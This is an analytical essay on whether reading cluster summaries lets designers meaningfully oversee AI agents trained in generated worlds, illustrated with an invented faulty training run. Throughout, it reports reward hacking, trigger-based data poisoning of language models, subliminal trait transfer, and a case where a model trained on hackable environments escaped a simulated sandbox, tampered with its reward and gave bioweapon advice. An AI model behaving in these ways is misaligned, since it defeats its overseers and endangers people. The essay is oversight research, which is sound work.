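# Whether reading cluster summaries gives humans meaningful oversight of generated training worlds

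## Generated training worlds and four ways to review them

A world model predicts what happens next in an environment, given what has happened so far and what an agent does. If it can do this step after step, it can also generate an environment for an agent to act in. Developers have begun to train AI agents in these generated worlds, whereas most earlier agents learned in games and simulators that programmers had built by hand.

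Generated training worlds are attractive because designers can make so many of them. A designer can start a new world by typing a sentence, and a language model can write the sentences, so a training run can soon hold more worlds than anyone could look at. An agent learns whatever its worlds reward, even when the reward is a mistake. One proposed remedy is to have a program group similar worlds and a language model describe each group, so that designers read a few hundred descriptions instead of the worlds themselves. Whether this is meaningful oversight depends on which faults designers would notice from the descriptions, and which they would have found by spending the same time another way.

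### How an agent trains inside a world model

Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions jointly, and adopts a definition wide enough to cover them all. Only the narrower sense given above fits training, because an agent can't practise in a world that doesn't change in response to its actions.

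Zhu describes the interaction as a loop. The environment and the task stay fixed during an episode, which is one run of an agent in one world from start to finish. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a video frame, which may show only part of the environment's underlying state. It picks an action based on the task and everything it has observed and done so far. The next state depends on the old state and the action, and the agent then receives a new observation. The reward is a score, and training adjusts the agent to raise its total reward, averaged over many environments and tasks.

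In a hand-built simulator, programmers write the rule by which the state changes. A world model learns a substitute for that rule from recordings. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which deals with worlds made of text, gives it roughly this form:

oₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₀ … oₜ, a₀ … aₜ)

Here c is the prompt that sets up the world, the o's are observations, the a's are actions and f is the trained model. The formula contains no separate record of the state. If the agent put a file in a folder ten steps ago, the model has to infer the file's location from the history each time it matters.

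In Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, the observations are video. A text prompt starts a world that a user can move through in real time, at 24 frames per second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). Google DeepMind tested it with SIMA, its agent for 3D virtual worlds. The researchers gave SIMA a goal, SIMA sent navigation actions, and Genie 3, which had no information about the goal, generated the frames that followed. Such a world therefore doesn't score the agent, and the developers have to add a judge.

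### What developers have done so far

That test ran an agent in generated worlds without training it there. Training came a few months later, in a cycle the SIMA Team describes in *SIMA 2* (2025). One copy of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, proposes a task that looks achievable from where the agent stands. The agent tries it, and another copy of Gemini scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100 under a rubric, with 50 or more counting as success. The scored attempts go into a bank of experience, which the team uses to train the next version of the agent. Google DeepMind stresses in its announcement of SIMA 2 (2025) that the agent improves this way without human demonstrations or intervention. However, the team had earlier used a small set of human preferences between pairs of attempts to adjust the rubric until its scores agreed with them.

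The SIMA Team ran this cycle inside photorealistic Genie 3 worlds. The agent trained on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and the team then tested it in unfamiliar natural scenes. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the held-out ones. The team calls this a "preliminary" example, which is fair because the evidence consists of scores. If the judge consistently missed a certain kind of mistake, it would reward that mistake during training and then count it as progress. The agent could then get a high reward without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. For ASKA, a commercial survival game, the team also had a check that didn't depend on the judge. People instructed the trained agent by hand, and it got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour.

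Dreamer 4, also from Google DeepMind, learned more completely inside its own model, though only for one game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, then taught it to predict rewards using events logged in the recordings. In the last phase, the agent practised on sequences that the model generated, with the predicted rewards as its score, without playing the game itself. It then obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game. That rate is low, but the task takes experienced players about 20 minutes, and no earlier agent had learned to do it from recordings alone. The generated sequences all started from moments in the recordings, so Dreamer 4 is good evidence that an agent can learn from generated experience but provides little evidence about worlds that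 a model invents from a prompt.

The best evidence on generating training worlds in large numbers comes from text-based ones. The Qwen Team expanded a small pool of real records of an assistant doing office chores (scheduling, sorting email, managing files) into about 4,000 simulated environments, each with a generated rubric that supplied the reward. An agent trained in them improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of such chores and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another.

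A second experiment from the same team bears more directly on oversight. The team built 1,000 fictional worlds for practising web search and instructed the world model to keep full answers out of the search results, so that the agent had to open pages to find them. Over training, the agent went from opening about 2.5 pages per attempt to about 4. An agent trained on a live search engine dropped from 2.5 to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough information. The designers of the fictional worlds chose to withhold answers and wanted the habit this taught, but a property that nobody chose would teach a habit just as well. A hazard is a property of the training worlds that could teach the agent something its designers do not want.

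The Qwen Team raises the worry that an agent might exploit quirks of the simulator, but argues that gains on tests in real environments eliminate this worry. That seems too strong, because the gains show that the agent learned something useful but not what else it learned.

Training agents in Genie 4, which Google DeepMind released as a research preview on October 27, 2026, is still a proposal. The *Genie 4* page lists, under "Future applications", worlds in which agents like SIMA learn new skills. It also shows an early robotics experiment in which a Gemini model writes a step-by-step plan and Genie 4 renders a robot carrying it out, but it reports no agent that learned from this simulation.

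### Why nobody can fully inspect such a world beforehand

*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), points out that a conventional game engine stores whether a door is locked, even while the player is elsewhere. An inspector could list every door before anyone plays. Some AI-made worlds can also be inspected in advance. The pipeline in *Agent World Model* (2026) produced 1,000 environments as program code backed by databases, which a reviewer can read and run. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) treats world models, which offer wide coverage of new worlds, as complementary to programs, which offer structured data and ways to verify it.

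Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that Genie 3 creates its worlds frame by frame from a description and the user's actions, with no explicit 3D model underneath. It has no list of the doors in a world, and the room behind a door does not exist until the user opens it. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) introduced the public web version, in which a user can preview and edit a starting image, but the model generates the path ahead only as the user moves.

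Reviewers can't explore every possibility in advance. An agent that chooses among four actions ten times can take 4¹⁰ routes, a little over a million, and each may lead to different frames. World models also usually sample their output at random, so the same actions can produce different worlds. Because the agent changes as it trains, running one version through a world first gives only a rough idea of where a later version will go.

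A generated world can also start well and become inconsistent later. Genie 3's visual memory reaches back about a minute, and The Indian Express reported in *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes. Google DeepMind lists drifting objects and details among Genie 4's limitations. Popular AI collected viewers' reports of such drift in the launch footage, including a castle tower that turned from square to round. These are casual observations, but anyone can check them against the video. Dreamer 4 works from only 9.6 seconds of context. People playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, compared with 5 for the best earlier Minecraft model, but inventory items sometimes changed over time.

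A designer can still read the prompt, the task and the judge's rubric before training starts. The video, actions and score are available only after the episode has run. The training method determines whether there is time to review them before the agent learns from them. SIMA 2 stores scored attempts in a bank before training on them, which leaves time for review. Dreamer 4 learns from sequences as its model generates them, in a compressed form that Hafner and colleagues had to decode into video for people to see. A developer who wanted to review these sequences before training would have to add a step to save and decode them.

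### Reading the map, watching, spot-checking and searching

A program makes a map of the episodes in a few steps. A model that can process video writes a short description of each episode. Another model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then groups episodes whose vectors are close together into clusters. A language model takes some members of each cluster and writes a cluster summary, a short description of what those members have in common. The designer reads the resulting map, which is the full set of clusters with their sizes and summaries. Each step leaves out some information, and the designer sees only what remains after the last step.

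Reading the map takes a person the least time. The obvious alternative is per-episode review, in which people inspect episodes individually. The SIMA Team did this to evaluate its agent on tasks that no program could check. Raters watched a video of each attempt and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Because raters did not always agree, the team collected five independent ratings per video. The team notes that this costs more than automatic checks. The raters' job was also narrower than oversight requires, because they knew the task and only had to judge success.

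A stratified spot-check is a compromise in which the designer inspects a few episodes from every cluster. It uses the grouping without relying on the summaries, and it reaches small clusters that a plain random sample could easily miss. In a targeted search, a program or model scans every episode for one hazard named in advance, and a person looks at whatever it flags, but someone must first have thought of the hazard. Designers can combine these methods, for instance by opening a few episodes from a cluster whose summary looks odd.

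### An invented training run

Suppose a developer has generated 1,000,000 worlds and run one episode in each. This is far more than the 4,000 environments of *Qwen-AgentWorld*, but a map is tempting at this scale. A program sorts the episodes into 500 clusters, which vary considerably in size and average 2,000 episodes each. A language model summarizes each cluster from 50 of its episodes, so the summaries draw on 25,000 episodes, or 2.5% of the collection.

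If a person needs 1 minute to read a summary and 3 minutes to watch an episode, reading the whole map takes 500 minutes, a little over 8 hours. Watching every episode takes 50,000 hours, about 25 years of full-time work for one person, and collecting five ratings per episode would take 125 years. Spot-checking takes 25 hours for each episode watched per cluster.

The collection has four faults, which differ in kind as well as in size:

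| Fault | Episodes affected | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No world contains a night scene | None to point to | – |
| Dropping a box scores as delivering it | 300, making up one warehouse cluster | 0.03% |
| A door lets the agent through if it backs into it | 500, one in each cluster | 0.05% |
| The log holds a reward that belongs to another episode | 20,000 | 2% |

An agent trained on this collection would get no practice in the dark. In warehouses it could learn to drop boxes, which is a clear case of reward hacking. It might also learn to reverse into closed doors, although 500 episodes in a million may be too few to teach it this. A bookkeeping error also misplaced rewards, so the videos look normal but the scores attached to them are wrong. The designer starts reviewing the run without knowing about any of these four problems.

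## Deciding what the review has to catch

A designer could read the 500 summaries in a day and approve the training run. Whether this counts as oversight depends on what the designer could learn from the summaries and do about it. Laws and guidelines on AI often call for "meaningful" human control, a phrase that comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) describes the concept as still vague and contested in law, and warns that involving a person guarantees little when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. A program that generates a million worlds is such a system.

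### A working test

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms and take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this only under four conditions. Causal power means being able to change the system or its effects; a stop button that doesn't work gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access means knowing enough about the risk and what would reduce it. Self-control means being able to choose an action and follow through, which a bored or exhausted person may not manage. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

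Epistemic access is the condition most in doubt for someone reading a map. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, break it down further by treating monitoring as a search for cues. They ask whether the relevant information is available, and whether the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. They then ask whether the overseer can act and whether a suitable action is feasible. Their framework counts developers who study aggregate data and retrain a system as overseers, so oversight doesn't require looking at every output.

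A designer can also be right by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, rule this out with a condition they call tracking, which they adapt from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Roughly, a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. Their example is a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It did well, but it was responding to the snow in most of the wolf photos, and would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. By the same test, a cluster summary should read differently when a hazard is present than when it is absent. If a summary reads "the agent delivers boxes in a warehouse" whether the agent sets the boxes down or drops them, it gives the designer no grounds to believe the warehouse worlds are sound.

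Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a condition called tracing, which requires at least one person both to understand what the system can do and to accept that others will hold them responsible for it. In their example, a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. A map could also leave understanding and responsibility with different people. Its engineers know that each summary draws on 50 episodes, but the designer who approves the run may assume that it describes all 2,000.

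These conditions suggest a working test. Oversight of a hazard is meaningful to the extent that the designer notices the hazard, judges it rightly and can change the training in time. All three have to happen, so the chances multiply:

P(fixed) = P(noticed) × P(judged rightly, if noticed) × P(changed in time, if judged rightly)

If each of the three steps succeeds 80% of the time, the designer fixes only about 51% of the hazards. Better summaries can raise the success rate of the first step and perhaps the second, but they don't help a developer whose training run has already finished.

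Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes repairs to the company's own training environments, reports a case in which the second step failed because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. It also reports a case in which the third step succeeded, when the company noticed reward hacking and discarded three days of training. Catching a problem "in time" can therefore include catching it after training starts, as long as the developer has saved earlier versions of the agent to return to.

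The test optimistically assumes that the overseer has self-control and fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues warn about overseers with conflicting roles, and a designer who also has to start the run on schedule has such a conflict.

### When oversight gives false assurance

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to provide the required oversight. He argues that the policies also do harm by creating a false sense of security, which lets agencies keep using faulty algorithms and lets both agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the results. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of an illusion of control when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

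If Green's argument applies to maps, reading one could be worse than reading nothing. A developer with 500 reassuring summaries might skip precautions they would take if they knew nobody had reviewed the worlds, such as starting with a small run or testing the agent more heavily afterwards.

Recent evidence supports some of this pessimism. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds with an AI's help. As the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%, the participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. These unaided answers did not become less accurate, so participants were abandoning correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Afterwards,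 only 12.5% mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

In this laboratory task, people judged one recording at a time after reading that the AI was 96% accurate, whereas a designer with a map looks for patterns across a collection. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that developers and hospitals may be better placed than individual physicians to catch malfunctions, because they can use tools that track shifts across many cases. A map is roughly such a tool. But the designer is also reading a model's account of the evidence, and may defer to it as the physicians did.

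Green's critics mostly dispute how broadly his conclusion applies. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which human operators caught errors by automated systems, and research on what helps them do so, but call the overall results mixed. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that researchers still debate the evidence on human bias, but agrees with Green that the remedy is institutional design. He proposes building distrust of overseers into their role, for example by requiring them to decide collectively and justify their decisions. A developer could apply this to a map by requiring a written reason and a second person's agreement before anyone dismisses a strange cluster.

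Neither reply establishes that overseers usually succeed. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it, and it seems reasonable to require the same evidence for maps.

### Five kinds of hazard

What a designer can notice depends on the trace that a hazard leaves.

A collection can have the wrong mix of episodes, or a gap, even if every episode is fine on its own. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. No single level contained a mistake, so to notice this kind of problem a reviewer needs both an overview of the collection and an idea of what it ought to contain.

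A hazard is concentrated when its cases fall in one or a few clusters. This happens when the fault correlates with a feature that the clustering program uses to group episodes, such as the setting or the task. A hazard is diffuse when its cases are spread thinly over many clusters because the fault has little to do with those features.

Some hazards appear only when the agent acts in a certain way. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a simulated body that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited a bug in the simulator to scoot along horizontally. A recording of a body walking normally would not have revealed the bug. Programmers can look for such a bug in a simulator's code, but a world model has no written rules for how doors or floors behave, so a reviewer has to wait for an agent to try the action that triggers the hazard.

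Finally, the fault can be in the score, the log or the training code rather than the content. Rogero recounts how OpenAI built a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers, to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. It happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT started mentioning them more often. An answer that mentions a goblin looks harmless, so the fault is visible only when someone compares the scores of answers with and without goblins.

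These kinds overlap. Whether a hazard is concentrated or diffuse depends on where its cases are, while the need for a certain action, or for the score, concerns what a reviewer must see to recognize a case. The faults in the invented training run fit as follows:

| Fault | Kind or kinds | What a reviewer would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| No world contains a night scene | Gap | A type of scene is missing from the whole collection |
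| Dropping a box scores as delivering it | Concentrated; shows only when the agent drops a box; partly outside the content | A box falls and the reward is high |
| A door lets the agent through if it backs into it | Diffuse; shows only when the agent backs into the door | The agent passes through a closed door |
| The log holds a reward that belongs to another episode | Outside the content; diffuse if the error strikes at random | The reward doesn't fit what happened in the video |

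The box fault is partly outside the content because the video shows only a dropped box, and a reviewer needs the score to see that anything is wrong. The 500 door episodes are those in which the agent happened to back into the door. Other worlds may contain doors that would behave the same way, but their recordings look ordinary. If the logging error occurred at random, it affected about 40 episodes in a cluster of average size.

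### Whether rare hazards matter

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data, gives designers a reason not to save time by ignoring everything that affects fewer than 1 episode in 1,000. That cutoff would exclude both the box and the door from review.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each containing a snippet of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training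 text. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a specific task. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

The number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share of the training data. This doesn't establish that the box fault, with 300 cases, or the door fault, with 500, would teach the agent anything. The poisoned documents came from a deliberate attacker and all linked the same trigger to the same kind of output, whereas accidental faults are usually messier. The attack failed with 100 documents, and in a related experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviors and did not check whether these survive the safety training that developers normally add. Their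 models also learned by predicting text, while an agent in a generated world learns from reward.

Training on reward could make a rare hazard more or less important. An agent that never tries the faulty action learns nothing from it. If the agent tries it and earns a high reward, training makes the action more likely, so the fault appears in more episodes. Suppose 10,000 of the million worlds have the faulty door and the agent backs into it in 5% of them, which yields the 500 episodes. If training raises that rate to 50%, the next million episodes will include 5,000 cases, and a review of the first million will have understated the problem tenfold. This can happen only if the developer keeps generating episodes with the current agent, because the number stays at 500 in a fixed set of recorded attempts.

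An experiment by Anthropic suggests that training on faulty worlds can also cause bad behavior well outside them. The company collected 80 of its real training environments where models had hacked the reward or a quality review had found that they could. It deliberately trained a large Claude model on them, then placed it in simulated scenarios where another language model generated the results of its actions. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved as badly.

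However, Anthropic chose all 80 environments because they were open to cheating, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a run where one world in a thousand has a fault. The damage can also be more limited, as Yudelson and Ivanov found when they trained two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a diverse set of hackable coding environments. Both models learned to hack rewards, including in new environments with a different structure, but according to the post's title this happened "without egregious misalignment". Both experiments suggest that cheating can carry over from the environments where a model learned it. An agent that learned to drop boxes in warehouses might therefore look for similar shortcuts elsewhere, although all of this evidence comes from language models, not agents in generated video worlds.

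Subliminal learning raises a different problem because every example may carry the hazard without any sign that a reviewer could read. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the original 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues, who, for example, instructed a language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they trained a second model on the numbers, which never mentioned cats, the second model sometimes began to favor cats in its answers. They found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models and also showed it in a smaller open one. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, which would make the effect less general than it first appeared. The experiments also passed text between language models, so they don't show whether a world model's video could carry a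 trait in the same way. If it could, neither reading summaries nor watching episodes would reveal the trait.

### The case for checking the mixture first

A designer with one day to spend could still argue for studying the overall mixture and leaving the rare faults alone. Training pushes the agent toward a higher average reward. If a fault appears in a share q of episodes, and exploiting it earns d extra points each time, the exploit raises the average by only q × d. With scores from 0 to 100, the box fault can add at most 0.0003 × 100 = 0.03 points. A habit that earns 5 extra points in every episode raises the average by 5, over 150 times as much.

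Several known failures fit this argument. The agent that learned to run right had found the coin at the right end of every level. Rogero cites a pneumonia-detection program that learned to recognize scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The Qwen Team applied the rule about withholding answers throughout its fictional worlds for web search, and the agent's habits changed accordingly. When a fault is rare, the sound episodes may also teach the agent better habits, as the clean text did for the poisoned models, but when a bias runs through the whole collection, there are no sound episodes to correct it.

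The calculation is less reassuring when the agent can tell which world it is in. An agent that walked backwards everywhere would lose time in most worlds, so training would discourage the habit. But an agent that drops boxes only in warehouses loses nothing in other worlds, so the habit can persist even if it brings only a tiny gain, as long as nothing discourages it. The poisoned models similarly produced gibberish only when the prompt contained the trigger. None of these experiments compared a skewed mixture with a rare fault in the same training run, so reviewers still have to use their judgment in dividing a day between the two.

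It seems sensible to check the mixture first, since it affects what the agent learns everywhere. A rare hazard deserves attention if it rewards the agent consistently, the agent can repeat it at will, and the habit would do harm elsewhere. By that standard, the box fault is more urgent than the door, even though it affects fewer episodes, because it gives the agent full reward for failing at its task. The misplaced rewards are far more common than either. If they are random, they mostly add noise and slow learning, but if the error tends to give high rewards to one kind of failure, the agent could learn to fail in that way.

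## What a cluster summary keeps and what it loses

A two-sentence summary of 2,000 episodes has to leave out nearly everything. This is harmless if the missing details are unimportant, but the procedure doesn't separate unimportant details from hazardous ones. Whether a designer can notice a faulty episode therefore depends on what happens to it at each step between the recording and the finished map.

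### How Clio makes a map

The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude assistant without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) includes both the procedure and the prompts. A language model reads each conversation and answers one question about it, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. The system then converts each answer into a vector of 768 numbers and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group the vectors into as many clusters as the analyst has chosen.

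To describe a cluster, a stronger language model reads the answers from 50 randomly chosen members and 50 answers from conversations close to the cluster but outside it, so that it can see what distinguishes the cluster. It then writes a two-sentence summary and a name of at most ten words. Clio groups the clusters into broader ones and names each broader cluster based on the clusters inside it, so an analyst who reads only the top level is several rounds of summarizing away from any conversation.

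Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a simplified version of Clio at Google Research for *URANIA*, with about 150 conversations per cluster. The invented training run uses Clio's method, but with video episodes instead of conversations and much larger clusters.

### The chance of reaching the reader

Take one of the 500 episodes in which the agent backs through a closed door. The designer can learn of it from the map only if it survives five steps:

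P(reaches the reader) = P(described) × P(clustered, if described) × P(sampled, if clustered) × P(named, if sampled) × P(shown, if named)

"Described" means the description mentions the fault, and "named" means the cluster summary mentions it. Each factor is the chance that an episode passes one step, given that it passed all the earlier ones. The product is an upper limit on how often a designer who relies on the map alone can notice the hazard, which is the first step of oversight. It doesn't measure how well people understand the summaries they read.

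### Describing the episode

The later steps work only from the description, so they cannot recover a detail that it omits. The describing model might detect the agent passing through the door but leave this out because it is irrelevant to the question, or it might fail to identify the event as odd.

Evidence from generated video suggests that the second failure is common. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) showed 16 untrained viewers and ten AI models a mix of real clips and generated clips with clear physical glitches. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed the glitches in 74.4% of the faulty third-person clips and 90.1% of the first-person ones. The researchers also scored each judge by the percentage of real clips accepted as realistic minus the percentage of faulty clips accepted, so a judge who can't tell them apart scores zero. The human viewers scored 25 to 37 points on third-person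 clips and 48 to 62 on first-person ones, depending on which model generated the video, while the best AI models scored 19 and 10. Giving the AI judges different frames or more time to reason made little difference.

A useful description must also identify the fault correctly. In *Spotlight*, Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues (2025) had people mark 1,604 errors in 600 generated videos. When both the timing and the explanation had to match, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 12.6% of the errors and a person found 26.8%. A cluster summary doesn't need the timing, and on explanations alone the gap was smaller, with the model at 26.7% and a person at 34.4%. The low human figures suggest that people often disagree about what counts as an error, so some of the model's misses may be matters of judgment. The videos averaged 6.5 seconds, but an episode can run for minutes, so the describing model has far more to watch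 and must leave much more out of a two-sentence description.

Newer models seem only modestly better. *PhysTrace* (Yoo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if simulated events were physically possible, including cases where solid objects pass through each other. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.4 scored 53.6%, against 52.3% for the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59.8%, against 55.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A procedure in which a model writes what it expects to see, given what has happened so far, and a program measures how well the video fits scored 67.2%. But this procedure only had to pick the impossible video out of a pair, and a designer usually has no normal copy of an episode for comparison.

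Better procedures help. In *Optimising VLM Harnesses to Localise Errors in Generated Videos*, Yadav, Kurian and colleagues (2026) had a language model search for better ways to use a small video model, such as changing which frames it inspects. They measured the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. On the *Spotlight* videos, F1 rose to 0.234, from 0.173 for the best earlier method. On a second benchmark, the same procedure flagged nearly every real clip as faulty. Repeating the search on examples from that benchmark cut false alarms to 7.5%.

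A model describing an invented world also has to know that world's rules. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* that a flying boat is a fault in one game and normal in another. In their example from Human: Fall Flat, a game whose characters flop about by design, a model reported the floppy limbs as a glitch and missed a crane that was coming apart. The researchers then had models keep notes on each game and argue for and against every suspected glitch, which raised the average F1 of six small open models from 0.14 to 0.36. A world generated from a sentence has no stated rules beyond that sentence, so distinguishing faults from intended behavior may be even harder there.

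These rates won't carry over exactly. None of the tests covered the strongest models of late 2026 or used recordings of agents training in generated worlds. The tests also all told the model to look for faults, and a model asked a general question about an episode would probably report fewer. Some older scores may also be too generous, since *TRAVL* (2025) found that an earlier benchmark let models guess the expected answer from its wording without watching the video. A developer should test whether descriptions mention physical faults before relying on them.

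### Vectors, clusters and harmless lookalikes

Suppose the summary does mention that the door was closed: "The agent crossed an office and backed through a closed door to reach the printer." Most of this sentence is about an office, a door and a printer, so its vector will probably lie close to the vectors for episodes in which the agent opened the door first.

K-means then works against rare faults. It places the centers of its clusters so that the squared distances from the vectors to their centers add up to as little as possible. Suppose it splits a cluster of n episodes in two, with a share p on one side and a distance δ between the centers of the two parts. The split lowers the total by

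n × p × (1 − p) × δ²

Splitting 2,000 episodes into equal halves, such as carpeted and tiled offices, reduces the total squared distance from episodes to their cluster centers by 500 × δ², where δ is the distance between the two new centers. Giving the single door episode its own cluster reduces the total by only about 1 × δ². To match the split by flooring, the door episode would have to be about 22 times as far from the center of the other episodes as the carpeted and tiled centers are from each other.

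K-means assigns every episode to a cluster, so the door episode at least stays on the map. Some other algorithms, such as HDBSCAN, can label isolated vectors as noise. A map that shows only the clusters then leaves out the strangest episodes, which may be the ones most worth opening.

A developer could compute vectors from the video instead of the description, but these may also miss the fault. The procedure in *PhysTrace*, which compares a vector of the video with a vector of the text, did no better than chance when Yoo and colleagues removed its record of earlier events. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a more general problem. Networks learn to ignore variation that is irrelevant to their task, so clusters made from their vectors can miss faults that depend on it.

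Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, called hidden stratification, in which a good average conceals poor results in an unlabeled subgroup of a category. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, but only 0.77 on patients without one, who were the ones in danger because nobody had treated them yet. The overall score mostly reflected the treated patients, who needed the model least, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had drains.

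Average rewards can hide a fault in the same way. Suppose episodes average 50 points across the collection and 80 in one cluster. If 2% of that cluster's rewards mistakenly come from other episodes, its average drops only to 79.4.

Clustering can sometimes expose a hidden subgroup. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means to images of collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster where the model made many errors and 84% in a cluster where it made few. A person looking through both clusters could well have spotted the difference. But on a set of bone X-rays, the method barely separated the known subgroups, with metal hardware in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. Clustering works only if the vectors separate the subgroups that matter. The researchers could also look for clusters with many errors because they knew the right diagnosis for every image. A designer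 of training worlds often has only the reward, which may be wrong.

Sorting episodes by recorded labels, such as task or prompt, isn't a reliable alternative. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures in medical imaging don't always match the information developers have recorded.

### From 2,000 descriptions to two sentences

The summarizing model reads 50 descriptions from each cluster. If a share q of the cluster has a fault, the chance that the sample contains at least one case is about

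1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

The sample has a 92% chance of including a fault that occurs in 5% of the cluster's episodes. The chance falls to 2.5% for a fault that occurs in 0.05%, such as a single door episode among 2,000. Across 500 clusters of average size, each with one door episode, the samples will contain about 12 of the 500. If the describing model detects a quarter of such faults, as Gemini 3.0 Pro did in third-person clips, the descriptions of about three of those 12 episodes will mention the fault.

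Each of these three is one description among 50. Clio prompts the model to choose a name "reflective of most of the statements", and the simplified version at Google Research also aims for the central theme. A summary that does this well leaves out the door fault. Suppose the model still mentions a one-off oddity 1 time in 20. The chance of a given door episode reaching the reader is then 0.25 × 1 × 0.025 × 0.05 × 1, or about 0.0003, and the chance of the door fault appearing anywhere in the 500 summaries is about 1 in 7.

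The misplaced rewards are 40 times as common, but they are only slightly more likely to appear in the summary. A sample contains one of them on average, and 64% of samples contain at least one, but that is still a single odd description among 50.

The box fault is different because all 50 episodes sampled from its cluster contain it. The summary could therefore mention it even if the describing model often left it out. If only a quarter of the descriptions mentioned that the box fell, the summarizing model would still read about 12 mentions. But if the describing model omits the fall every time, so that all 50 descriptions read "the agent took a box to the shelf", the summary will read much the same.

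A larger sample wouldn't help much with the door. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that each description takes about 100 tokens, or word fragments, and that the summarizing model costs $3 per million tokens read. At that price, a model could read all million descriptions for about $300. But the door would then appear in one description in 2,000, which is even less typical than one in 50. Asking the model to list unusual events as well as the common theme would probably help more, but the summaries would be longer, and many would be full of harmless oddities.

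Smaller clusters would also preserve more detail. With 150 episodes in each, as in the version by Liu and colleagues, a million episodes would form about 6,700 clusters. At one summary a minute, the designer would need about 111 hours to read them all.

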